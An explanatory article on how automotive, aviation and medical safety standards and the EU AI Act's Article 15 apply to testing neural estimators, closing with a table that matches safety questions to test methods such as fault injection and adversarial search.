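Salako and Muhammad explain that for road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers risks from functional insufficiencies, where a system is unsafe although nothing has broken. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. A weak laser and thick fog can both weaken a LiDAR's echoes, so a tester might inject nearly the same data for either standard.

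The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO had a working draft of the next Part 1 in March 2026. The standard rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and assigns safety levels from A to D, with D the strictest. A table that Rapita Systems, a vendor of software-testing tools, adapted from Part 6 lists fault injection as "recommended" for levels A to C and "highly recommended" for D.

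A team could follow this recommendation without simulating a broken sensor. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which examines the 2011 edition, finds fault injection applicable to learned components, but its example is randomly changing a network's weights. It also points out a conflict with the standard's approach to software. Engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures but are expected to eliminate software errors on known inputs. Trained networks usually make some errors on their test data, and the paper concludes that each error needs careful examination.

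In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) criticised ISO/PAS 21448, the predecessor of the full standard ISO 21448 (2022), for offering no strict criteria for adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs. ISO 21448 covers functions that need awareness of the surroundings, such as emergency braking, so it may not apply to every neural estimator. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. That unit falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, and the same is probably true of a fuel-injection estimator.

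ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both older standards to AI and covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and inadequate outputs. ISO lists it as due for revision. According to the document, AI applications are too varied for detailed requirements, so it instead helps engineers build a safety argument for each project. An engineer who wants to omit a test would therefore have to defend premises like the ones above.

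The European Commission's online copy of *Article 15*, the EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. Neither paragraph prescribes a test or a maximum failure rate, but evidence about only random faults or only small attacks would leave one of the two paragraphs largely unaddressed.

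These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved Article 15's start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I.

Article 15 will not apply directly to some of those products. Section B of Annex I covers vehicles and aviation, and the 2026 regulation also moved machinery there. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section. For an aircraft's angle-of-attack estimator that counts as a safety component, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 could apply directly to a safety monitor in an artificial pancreas. But the Commission can limit the requirement if medical-device law already gives equivalent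 protection.

### Which test answers which question

The table matches common safety questions to tests of a neural estimator.

| Safety question | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this sensor dies or sticks? | Inject that fault under many operating conditions | Covers only the injected faults and conditions |
| How often will sensor faults cause failures? | Inject random faults, weighted by how often they occur in service | Needs reliable fault rates |
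| Which accidental fault does the most harm? | Search the fault list, as DriveFI does | Does not show how likely the fault is |
| How likely is ordinary noise to cause a bad estimate? | Measure probabilistic robustness with realistic noise | Needs the correct noise distribution |
| Can any change within the sensors' tolerance exceed the error limit? | Prove a worst-case bound | May be too loose, or take too long |
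| Can an attacker who controls one sensor cause a failure? | Run an adversarial search that may change only that sensor | A failed search proves nothing |
| Does the alarm sound, and does the backup take over? | Inject faults at the sensor in the complete system | Depends on realistic timing |
| Does the vehicle stay safe when the estimate is wrong? | Inject faults while the controller acts on the estimate | Depends on an accurate simulation |
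| How often does the estimator fail with healthy sensors? | Run it for a long time without faults | Very low rates take too long to show |
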